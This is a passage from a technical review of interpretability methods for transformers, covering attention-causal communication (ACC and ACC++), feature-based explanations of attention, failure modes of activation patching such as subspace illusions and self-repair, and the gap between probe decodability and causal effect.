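The total is 23.8. Franco and Crovella separate signal from noise by discarding the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Here, terms 1 and 3 sum to −0.2, so only term 2 remains.

Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 terms, and usually no more than 20 remained after this step, often just two or three. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six when it attended strongly to a token. Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, which makes sense for detecting whether two tokens are identical. Few terms remained on ordinary text, too. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that this sparse pattern emerges as a toy model trains.

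The stream is a sum of writes, so each remaining term can be split further by sender. Without the filtering step, many earlier heads appeared to contribute to mover heads 9.9 and 10.0, and the connections from the inhibition heads didn't stand out. After filtering, head 8.6 stood out for both mover heads, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9.

Franco and Crovella traced connections backward from the mover heads in this way for 256 sentences. For almost all the connections they then tested, subtracting the signal made the model worse at the task, and adding it again made the model better. The changes were tiny, with the cosine between the stream before and after a change at one receiver's input generally above 0.999. If only the most frequent connections are kept, 52% of the heads in the trace belong to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described, and the trace includes 69% of that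 circuit's heads.

### Attention-causal communication

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) formalized this approach as a problem they call attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head wouldn't have attended there if those components hadn't written in those directions.

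The softmax makes this hard to calculate, because the weight on one position depends on the scores of all the others. The poster for the paper, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, gives a linear substitute called relative attention. With $d$ positions available, it is the score of position $s$ minus the average score of the other positions:

$$\tilde c_{ds} = s_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \neq s} s_{dj}.$$

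Relative attention is positive whenever the attention weight on $s$ is above $1/d$, its share under uniform attention. So if the researcher removes contributions until relative attention is zero or negative, the weight must have fallen to $1/d$ or below.

The reverse doesn't hold. With three positions that score 2, 5 and −4, the relative attention of the first is 1.5, but its weight is only 0.05 because the second position dominates. The method can therefore keep removing contributions long after the head has stopped attending to the token, and so count senders that weren't needed.

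Franco and Crovella report that the relevant subspaces are consistently small and that intervening on them affects the model's performance. They also found "control signals" that cause attention sinks, in which a head with no information to move attends to a token such as the first one. A head can therefore count as listening when a signal keeps it from attending to anything useful.

### ACC++

The successor method, ACC++, appeared in 2026. Franco and colleagues treat each combination of one earlier component and one direction as a separate candidate signal. For a head in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, that makes about 5,900 candidates on the query side. They rank the candidates by their effect on the actual attention weight, using a technique called integrated gradients:

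$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt.$$

$C_{ij}$ is what candidate $i$ adds to the score of position $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The bracket compares what a candidate adds to the chosen position with what it adds to the competing ones. A candidate that raises every score by the same amount correctly gets zero.

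The method then removes candidates in order of rank and recalculates the attention weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. In the experiments on indirect object identification, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of available positions. The removed candidates are the signals. To build a circuit, the method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and repeats the procedure backward through the model. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from ACC:

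| Model | Components: ACC | Components: ACC++ | Connections: ACC | Connections: ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

These are averages per sentence. Most signals use a single direction, and the circuits overlap with those from patching about as much as the ACC circuits do. Removing the signals changed the model's performance substantially, and much more than removing random signals did.

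A connection in such a circuit doesn't mean that the sender matters on its own. Suppose a head can attend to ten positions, nine of which score 0, and three senders each add 2 to the score of the tenth:

| Senders removed | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.98 |
| One | 4 | 0.86 |
| Two | 2 | 0.45 |
| Three | 0 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.25, ACC++ would list all three as signals, although removing any one of them barely affects the head's attention. This helps find redundant senders, which tests of one sender at a time can miss. A claim about a single sender still needs a separate intervention on that sender.

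ACC++ also works by removal, on one sentence at a time, with no second sentence for comparison. It could therefore count a component that writes the same vector on every text as the source of a signal, even though that component sends no information. The test shows that a head's attention depends on what the component wrote. Testing whether the head responds to differences between the component's writes requires replacing one write with another. Because ACC++ explains attention weights, it tests the query and key routes, but not whether 7.9 copies what 3.0 wrote.

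Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal in words, based on texts where the signal was strong. A model then judged whether the description fit those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers call the descriptions suggestive but not conclusive. To pass, a description only has to fit better than it would fit random text, so even a 63% pass rate is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

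### Explaining attention through features

Kamath and colleagues split the two vectors instead of the matrix. They use sparse autoencoders to write the stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. If $z_a$ and $z'_b$ are the activations of features $f_a$ and $f_b$ at the query and key positions, the score becomes

$$\sum_{a,b} z_a z'_b\; f_a^\top W_{QK} f_b \;+\; \text{terms with bias or error}.$$

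Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend. For the value route, "head loadings" measure how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another at a later position.

Kamath and colleagues studied the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that copied "Sally" attended to it partly because of a feature for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the "Sally" token only where the selected heads computed their queries and keys. The model then predicted generic names for an aunt. This is path patching into several receivers at once, and the result is good evidence that some of those heads respond to the feature.

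Several pairs of features can drive the same attention head independently. When the aunt was called "Mary Sue" and the text ended with "Aunt Mary", one pair matched a feature for "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary". Another pair matched features for names of aunts and ules at both positions. Pairs that mixed features from the two contributed little. Removing a feature from one pair might therefore leave the head's attention largely unchanged, because the other pair still supports it.

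Other heads respond to combinations, much like the receiver in the XOR example. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model used "concordance heads", whose attention increases when the color fits the object, and "discordance heads", whose attention increases when it doesn't. A "yellow" feature raises a concordance head's score for "banana", while a "red" feature lowers it. One would expect the reverse for a tomato, so averaging the effect of "yellow" over many objects could hide the response. When Kamath and colleagues weakened "yellow" and added "red" on the query side, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

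Some of these experiments set features to negative values, which the features don't normally take. Setting a feature to zero is closer to a message the receiver might get, since most features are inactive on most texts. The feature method also doesn't identify a sender, whereas ACC++ identifies the component and the direction, but often not what the signal means.

A large term in the score doesn't guarantee attention either, because other positions may score higher. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that keep a head from attending elsewhere. Reconstruction error can also hide how a feature was computed. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, they found that heads attended to "1945" because of a "correct answer" feature, and that moving this feature to another option changed the model's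 choice. They couldn't fully explain how the model computed the feature, because the inputs from other tokens were hidden in the error terms.

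## How listening tests go wrong

A listening test can give a false positive for a connection that the network never uses. This mostly happens when the intervention puts the network in a state that no text would produce. The test can also miss a connection that the network uses all the time, because other components carry the same message or make up for its loss.

### States the network never reaches

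The listening test for head 7.9 combines the context from one sentence with a write from another. Each is natural, but the combination may not be. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disk. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disk of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk because it is 1.41 from the center.

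Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along a learned direction. All three shifted activations away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless, for instance if the shift lies in directions that no later layer uses. It is a problem if the shift activates part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs.

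Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. It has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and it assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero. The experimenters took activations from class B and added the average difference between the classes:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
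| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the class from B to A in both cases, as the experimenter expected. But in the first case it does so only through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between natural activations of the target class. In their example, this brings the sum back to zero, which they take to confirm that the effect was an artifact. But the nearest point is the midpoint between the two kinds of class A activation, which natural inputs never produce either. The correction also removes the effect in the second case, even though the patch there had worked through a unit that class A normally uses. These problems are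 another reason to insert real activations from closely matched sentences.

Replacing an activation with zero can be a surprisingly large change. Imagine a neuron whose activation is 3 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. Zero isn't neutral for this neuron, because it lies well beyond the value for "false". Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure such changes on a common scale. If $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one, then setting the neuron to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

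$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The neuron's own value has a dose of 1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the neuron's value on the other statement has a dose of −1. In the example, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5 on the true statement and 5 on the false one. The same ablation reverses the signal on the true statement and exaggerates it on the false one, and the experimenter chose neither dose. Using the neuron's average over all statements gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can still be large for a pair of statements if the neuron's values on them differ only slightly.

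One sign of an off-distribution change is a response outside the range that the receiver shows on ordinary text. A researcher can also check the receiver's input directly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to a component's natural activations. It then calculates how far a patched activation $a$ is from them:

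$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

By default, the library flags activations with $D$ above 2. That threshold is too low for long vectors, because a typical natural activation with 64 dimensions has a distance of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$. A better threshold for patched activations would be, say, the 95th percentile of $D$ among natural activations that weren't used to fit the distribution.

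An activation can pass this check and still trigger a hidden part of the network, so the researcher should also repeat the test in different contexts. When Grant and colleagues extended their example, the same patch produced class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others.

### A direction that transmits nothing

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a sender's whole output to find out which part carries the message. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce a convincing response even if the sender transmits nothing. They call this an interpretability illusion.

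The simplest case needs two coordinates. Coordinate $d$ tracks the property of interest, but no later component reads it. Coordinate $z$ is 0 on every input, but a later component would respond if it changed. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 replaces the amount of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h)\,v.$$

Take a run with $h = (1, 0)$, a source run with $h_{\text{source}} = (-1, 0)$, and the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The amount along $v$ is $1/\sqrt2$ in the first run and $-1/\sqrt2$ in the source, so the patch adds $-\sqrt2\,v = (-1, -1)$:

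| What the experimenter patches | $d$ | $z$ | Does the later component respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | – |
| Only $d$ | −1 | 0 | No |
| Only $z$ | 1 | 0 | No |
| Both coordinates | −1 | 0 | No |
| The diagonal direction | 0 | −1 | Yes |

The patch turns a difference in $d$, which nothing reads, into a change in $z$, which never changes on its own. The activation (0, −1) is off-distribution, even though the experimenter used only values from real runs.

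Any direction in the null space of an MLP layer's output matrix can serve as $d$, because changing the neurons' activations along it doesn't affect what the layer writes. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so this null space has at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads. The property they tested for was whether "John" or "Mary" comes first in the sentence. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to identifying the indirect object. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer in the desired way. They then evaluated the direction on sentences with new names and wording. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream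 after layer 8, where they took the null space to be the directions that the main mover heads' queries don't read.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", with 100% meaning that the preference disappeared:

| Patched part | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
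| Null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the learned direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole activation slightly increased the preference for "Mary". Most of the effect disappeared without the null-space part, which does nothing by itself. This is the pattern from the example with two coordinates. In the residual stream, all patches except the null-space part had similar effects, and the learned direction was close to the direction the mover heads' attention is most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the illusion doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

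The same pattern appeared in the larger GPT-2 XL, in experiments that changed the model's answers about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Changing an MLP's activation along learned directions could switch the answer, but replacing the whole activation hardly affected the answer.

### The reply to the illusion argument

Several of DAS's developers disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these results are facts about how networks represent information, and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them. They also object that the null-space check can reject a direction that everyone would consider genuine.

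Wu and colleagues use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. The network copies its input $x$ into two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_3$, while $h_2$ stays at 0. The output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so $h_3$ carries the signal. Wu and colleagues removed the null-space part of the $h_3$ direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that patching along this remainder retains only 20% of the effect.

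This figure depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. The patching formula requires a length of 1, so the remainder must be rescaled to $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt5$. If $x$ is 1 and its value in the source is 5, patching along this direction changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is then $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, so the patch retains the entire effect. Wu and colleagues, however, write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger.

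But the check doesn't work in this network. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden units, so removing the null-space part from the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ leaves the same remainder, and the illusory direction passes too. The check is more informative for an MLP with 768 output dimensions, but passing it doesn't prove that a direction is genuine.

Wu and colleagues also object that the learned direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. In their own experiment, they got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component can matter without changing the answer, because several components contribute to the same signal. Wu and colleagues' other results support this. When they trained a direction on one layer-8 head at a time, they scored 0% for every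 head, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as inhibition heads. A low score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The training may have found directions that each produce only one particular answer. This problem doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where they tested on new sentences.

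The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out, and that patching one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, since the effect also appears with random weights. Which interpretation is right matters for claims about what the MLP's neurons represent, but much less for a claim that the mover heads listen to this MLP, because the MLP can affect those heads only through its output, and replacing all of that output has little effect.

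Studies of attention heads can have the same problem. Head 7.9 reads values through 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, which leaves 704 that could serve as $d$. A researcher should therefore patch head 3.0's whole write before testing any single direction. If one direction has a much larger effect than the whole write, the researcher should explain why before counting the result as listening.

### Components that make up for a loss

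When an experimenter removes a component, later components may change their output in a way that preserves the answer. Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small: when they removed the mover heads, backup mover heads partly took over their work. In a study of how a language model recalls facts, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, which they named the Hydra effect.

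To measure compensation, researchers distinguish between a component's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what its write contributes to the answer's score without passing through any later component. The total effect is how much the score changes when the experimenter removes the component and everything after it can respond. Suppose a mover head contributes 3 points to the preference for "Mary" and a backup head contributes 0.5:

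| | Mover head | Backup head | Preference for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Mover head removed | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mover head removed, backup head frozen | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mover head's direct effect is 3, but removing it lowers the preference by only 1, because the backup head contributes 2 more than before. In general,

$$\text{change in score} \approx -\,\text{direct effect} + \text{self-repair}.$$

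Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used this relation to study individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on another input and averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair, so the phenomenon isn't limited to sentences about John and Mary.

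In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads matter in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main mover heads reduced the preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Looking only at how the answer changes when the mover heads are removed would therefore greatly underestimate how much those heads matter.

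Compensation also involves listening. If removing a mover head changes a backup head's output, the backup head is responding to the mover head, directly or through other components. It might respond only to the removal, or also to ordinary changes in the mover head's output.

Ahmad and colleagues' results favor the second explanation. They studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The experimenters moved these neurons gradually from their normal values to their values on the opposite statement, and measured how much other parts of the model supported the correct verdict. Within this range, the contribution of a part $r$ was close to a straight line:

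$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5. With the normal signal, at $\lambda = 1$, this part contributes −0.5, so it slightly opposes the verdict. It contributes 1 at the midpoint and 2.5 with the signal reversed. The part follows the same rule throughout, even though it looks like a backup that switches on after damage.

Of the 81 parts that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, which goes further than their evidence because they relied mainly on one task and selected parts whose weights favor or suppress words related to truth. However, Gong and colleagues'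 results are compatible with a gradual response, because the backup heads contributed more as the experimenters removed more of the mover heads.

Rescaling by normalization can also look like self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda considered it a partial explanation. Its role was smaller in later tests. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, and when Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed, the backup heads in their study kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

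A result from one version of a model may not apply to another. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of mover head 9.9 increased as the researchers trained GPT-2 small further on the same kind of sentence. They suspect the model gained more backup heads, but they didn't establish this.

Later components can't undo a change in head 7.9's output, so the main remedy is to record that output as well as the answer. To find out how much the answer depends on 7.9's output, the researcher can repeat the test with later components frozen. However, freezing combines outputs from two different runs, which can create another state that the network never reaches.

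### Two senders with the same message

Redundancy can hide listening even if no component compensates. Suppose that head 3.0 and another duplicate-token head both write that a name is a repeat, and that 7.9 responds fully if it receives this message from either:

| Head 3.0 | Other head | Response of 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Repeat | 1 |
| New | Repeat | 1 |
| Repeat | New | 1 |
| New | New | 0 |

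When two heads send redundant messages to head 7.9, changing either message alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests one sender at a time will wrongly conclude that 7.9 listens to neither. Recording the other sender's output during the test can distinguish redundancy from compensation, because that output changes only if the other sender is compensating.

The remedy is joint ablation, which removes or replaces both messages at once. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the effects of changing each message alone and $E_{AB}$ is the effect of changing both, the interaction is

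$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B.$$

In this example the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. If 7.9 instead needed both messages in order to respond, changing either message or both would have an effect of 1, and the interaction would be $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. Adding up the individual effects would then count the same response twice. A positive interaction can come from compensation as well as redundancy, so the researcher still needs to check whether the other sender's output changed.

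Gong and colleagues found that removing the mover heads and their backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately. Wang's copying experiment also shows why it matters to test heads in groups. Removing a whole community of heads did far more damage than removing only its five induction heads.

It is hard to know which senders to combine. Head 7.9 comes after 84 heads in earlier layers, which form 3,486 pairs and 95,284 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting with a group that the researcher already suspects. They remove that group, then compare how much damage removing each remaining head causes with the damage it causes in the intact model. A redundant or compensating head becomes more important once the group is gone, while an irrelevant head remains unimportant. If the researcher started with head 3.0, they would need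 to test only the other 83 earlier heads.

To test the method, experimenters removed the three mover heads and ranked all other heads by how much their importance grew. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

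The evidence is weaker beyond this well-known case. In 12 tests covering several types of heads, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method can suggest candidate connections, but the researcher still has to test each one.

A simpler check for redundant senders is to start from a sentence in which the name is new, so neither head sends a "repeat" message, and insert that message from head 3.0 alone. In the table above, this raises the response from 0 to 1, so the researcher can tell that 7.9 responds to 3.0 without having to find the other sender. If 7.9 needed both messages, this insertion would have no effect, but removing either message from a sentence with a repeated name would eliminate the response. Swapping messages in both directions therefore detects receivers that need only one message as well as those that need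 both.

### Signs and checks

| Error | Misleading result | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-distribution change | Positive | The receiver responds outside its normal range, or normally silent units become active | Use writes from closely matched sentences; compare the patched input's distance with that of natural inputs |
| Subspace illusion | Positive | One direction has a much larger effect than the sender's whole write | Patch the whole write; remove the part of the direction that the receiver can't read |
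| Compensation | Negative | The answer changes less than the direct effect predicts, and later components change their output | Record the receiver's own response; freeze later components |
| Redundant senders | Negative | Removing both senders has a larger effect than the separate removals combined, but neither changes its output when the other is removed | Ablate the senders jointly; insert the message where neither sends it |

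## Results where the two tests disagree

Once a researcher has run both tests and checked for these errors, there are four possible outcomes. For the claim that head 3.0 tells head 7.9 that a name is a repeat, each outcome permits a different description:

| Signaling | Listening | What the researcher can say | What still lacks support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Head 3.0's output carries information about repetition, and it affects head 7.9 | Head 3.0 tells head 7.9 that the name is a repeat |
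| Positive | Negative | Head 3.0's output correlates with repetition | The signal is a by-product |
| Negative | Positive | Head 3.0 affects head 7.9 | Any claim about content |
| Negative | Negative | The tests found no sign of a message about repetition | The two heads don't communicate |

In the second row, 7.9 does not use the signal, but another component may. Calling the signal a by-product therefore requires testing the other possible receivers as well.

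The third row means something different for components than for agents, because agents can respond to random symbols. An attention head is deterministic, so if two of its writes from real sentences produce different responses in 7.9, its output must depend on some property of the text. A listening-only result for a head therefore means that the probe missed the signal or tested for the wrong property, unless the replacement was something the head never writes, such as a vector of zeros.

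### Counting objects in images

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both kinds of disagreement between the tests in one model, a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The classifier computes its answer from an extra token called CLS. The images contained one to ten black shapes, each filling one patch or three. The model had 12 layers and reached 100% accuracy on training and test images.

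Huang and Chang tested signaling by training linear probes to predict the count from a single token. They tested listening by copying a token's activation from one image's run into another's. In the basic pair, one image contained objects A and B, and the other only A. The most informative patch copied the token for A. A is in both images, so this patch doesn't add or remove an object, and any effect must come from information the token carries about the rest of the image.

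| Token and layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object, early | Low | Copying B's token into the image without B changes the answer from 1 to 2 |
| Object, middle | Rising, but still weak | Copying A's token changes the answer to the source image's count |
| Object, final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, final | High | Changes the answer to the source image's count |

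Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

The object tokens in the final layers signal the count but no longer affect the answer. After the last layer, they cannot affect it, because a standard vision transformer's classifier uses only the CLS token. In the layers just before that, attention could still move information from the object tokens to CLS, but it apparently moves little by then.

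*Where's the Plan?* (2026), which examines whether language models plan rhymes in advance, describes how a signal can arise that nothing reads. If a model attends strongly from a line break to the rhyme word, the activation at the line break will contain information about the rhyme, even if no later computation reads it there. Similarly, an attention head in the counting model applies the same weights at every position, so a head that collects the count for CLS may also collect it for the object tokens.

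The CLS token in the middle layers is a less certain case. Later layers keep adding information to CLS, and in the patching experiment this information came from the target image's tokens and may have outweighed the copied count. To check, one could replace what later heads add to CLS with its average and see whether the copied count then determines the answer.

A probe can also succeed at so many layers that it doesn't help locate where a signal matters. In Chameleon-7B, a model that processes both images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, although the causal effect centered on layer 5. A probe restricted to the single direction used in the intervention was informative only in the first 16 layers, but it didn't identify layer 5 either. In another model, BAGEL, the signal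 could be decoded only at certain layers, but intervening on a single direction had no effect.

### What a listening-only result can mean

The middle-layer object tokens are harder to interpret because copying one switched the answer between 1 and 2, yet probes recovered the count from them poorly.

One possible reason is that the probe had to pick the right count out of ten, whereas the patch only had to shift the balance between 1 and 2. Suppose a token indicates perfectly whether the image contains one object or several, but nothing more. If all ten counts are equally common, the best probe would be right on every image with one object and on one in nine of the others. Its accuracy would be $0.1 + 0.9/9 = 20\%$, only twice chance, even though copying the token could switch the answer between 1 and 2 every time.

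The results with more objects fit a rough signal of this kind. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. It also rose only to 2 when the source image had four objects.

The signal could also be spread over many tokens or use a nonlinear code, or the tokens could carry an intermediate result that later layers use to compute the count. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still reading from the object tokens at this stage to build up the count in CLS, but they call this interpretation preliminary.

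A fairer comparison would train the probe to distinguish images with one object from images with two, the same two conditions used in the patch. If this probe succeeded, the result would no longer be listening-only. The sentence pairs for head 3.0 already meet this requirement.

### Input features and output features

Sparse-autoencoder features can also detect a concept well without being good at producing it. This matters for steering, in which an experimenter amplifies a feature to push the model's text toward a concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) on both abilities.

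Both scores start from a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that a feature's write direction favors most when the analyst projects it straight onto the model's vocabulary. For the input score, the analyst takes up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and collects the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share that is also on the list:

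$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, the experimenter greatly amplifies the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Let $r$ be the rank of the listed token that the model now considers most likely, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

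compared with the same prompt without the intervention.

A feature for the word "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

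In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Arad and colleagues describe features that scored high on both as rare, but don't give an exact share. About 60% of all features had an output score below 0.01.

These scores differ from the signaling and listening tests. A feature that is active on "peanut" and promotes "butter" has an input score of zero, although its activity depends entirely on the input. The low scores in the middle layers also don't rule out communication, because a feature there could carry information to a later attention head without directly promoting any of its listed tokens.

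Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens in each generated text were on the feature's list. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But some improvement was to be expected, because the output score already measures whether amplifying a feature promotes the tokens on its list.

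AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the benchmark combines the ratings. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of the larger model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These are improvements by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the new averages with the lower scores that AxBench's developers had published for sparse autoencoders, not with their own results before selection. The averages after selection also exclude every concept whose feature scored below 0.1.

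### Coefficients and steering effects

Researchers often choose a feature because its activity correlates with some behavior, and then intervene on it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how much such a correlation can differ from the effect of the intervention. They used four language models and eleven tasks, including factual recall, arithmetic and the indirect-object task from the running example.

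For each task, they selected the ten features with the largest coefficients. The coefficient $\beta$ is the slope of a line that predicts the log-probability of the right answer from how far the activation at the final position extends along the feature's direction. They then moved the activation a small step $\varepsilon$ along this direction $d$, both forward and backward, and measured the actual slope:

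$$T = \frac{F(h + \varepsilon d) - F(h - \varepsilon d)}{2\varepsilon},$$

where $F$ is the log-probability of the right answer, rescaled within each task. If the coefficient were a reliable guide to intervention, $\beta$ and $T$ would be about equal. Instead, the coefficient was typically hundreds of times larger:

| Model | Typical size of $\beta$ relative to $T$ | Opposite signs, all pairs | Opposite signs, both clearly nonzero |
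|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 130 times | 50% | 6 of 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 270 times | 43% | 10 of 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 400 times | 21% | 0 of 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 300 times | 40% | 6 of 22 |

A "pair" here is one feature on one task. The percentages of opposite signs are weak evidence because the coefficients are noisy, and Guo and colleagues calculate that noise alone would produce opposite signs in 48 to 49% of pairs. The last column is more reliable because it includes only pairs in which both the coefficient and the effect differed clearly from zero. In total, 22 of these 80 pairs had opposite signs. For the signs, Guo and colleagues estimated the effect from gradients, which agreed with the sign of $T$ in all 380 pairs. Noise can't explain the difference in size, since none of 20,000 simulations produced one as large in any of the models.

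An example from the same work shows how this gap can arise. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always have the same value, but only the second affects the answer. A probe on the first coordinate would predict the answer perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, even though changing that coordinate alone would have no effect.

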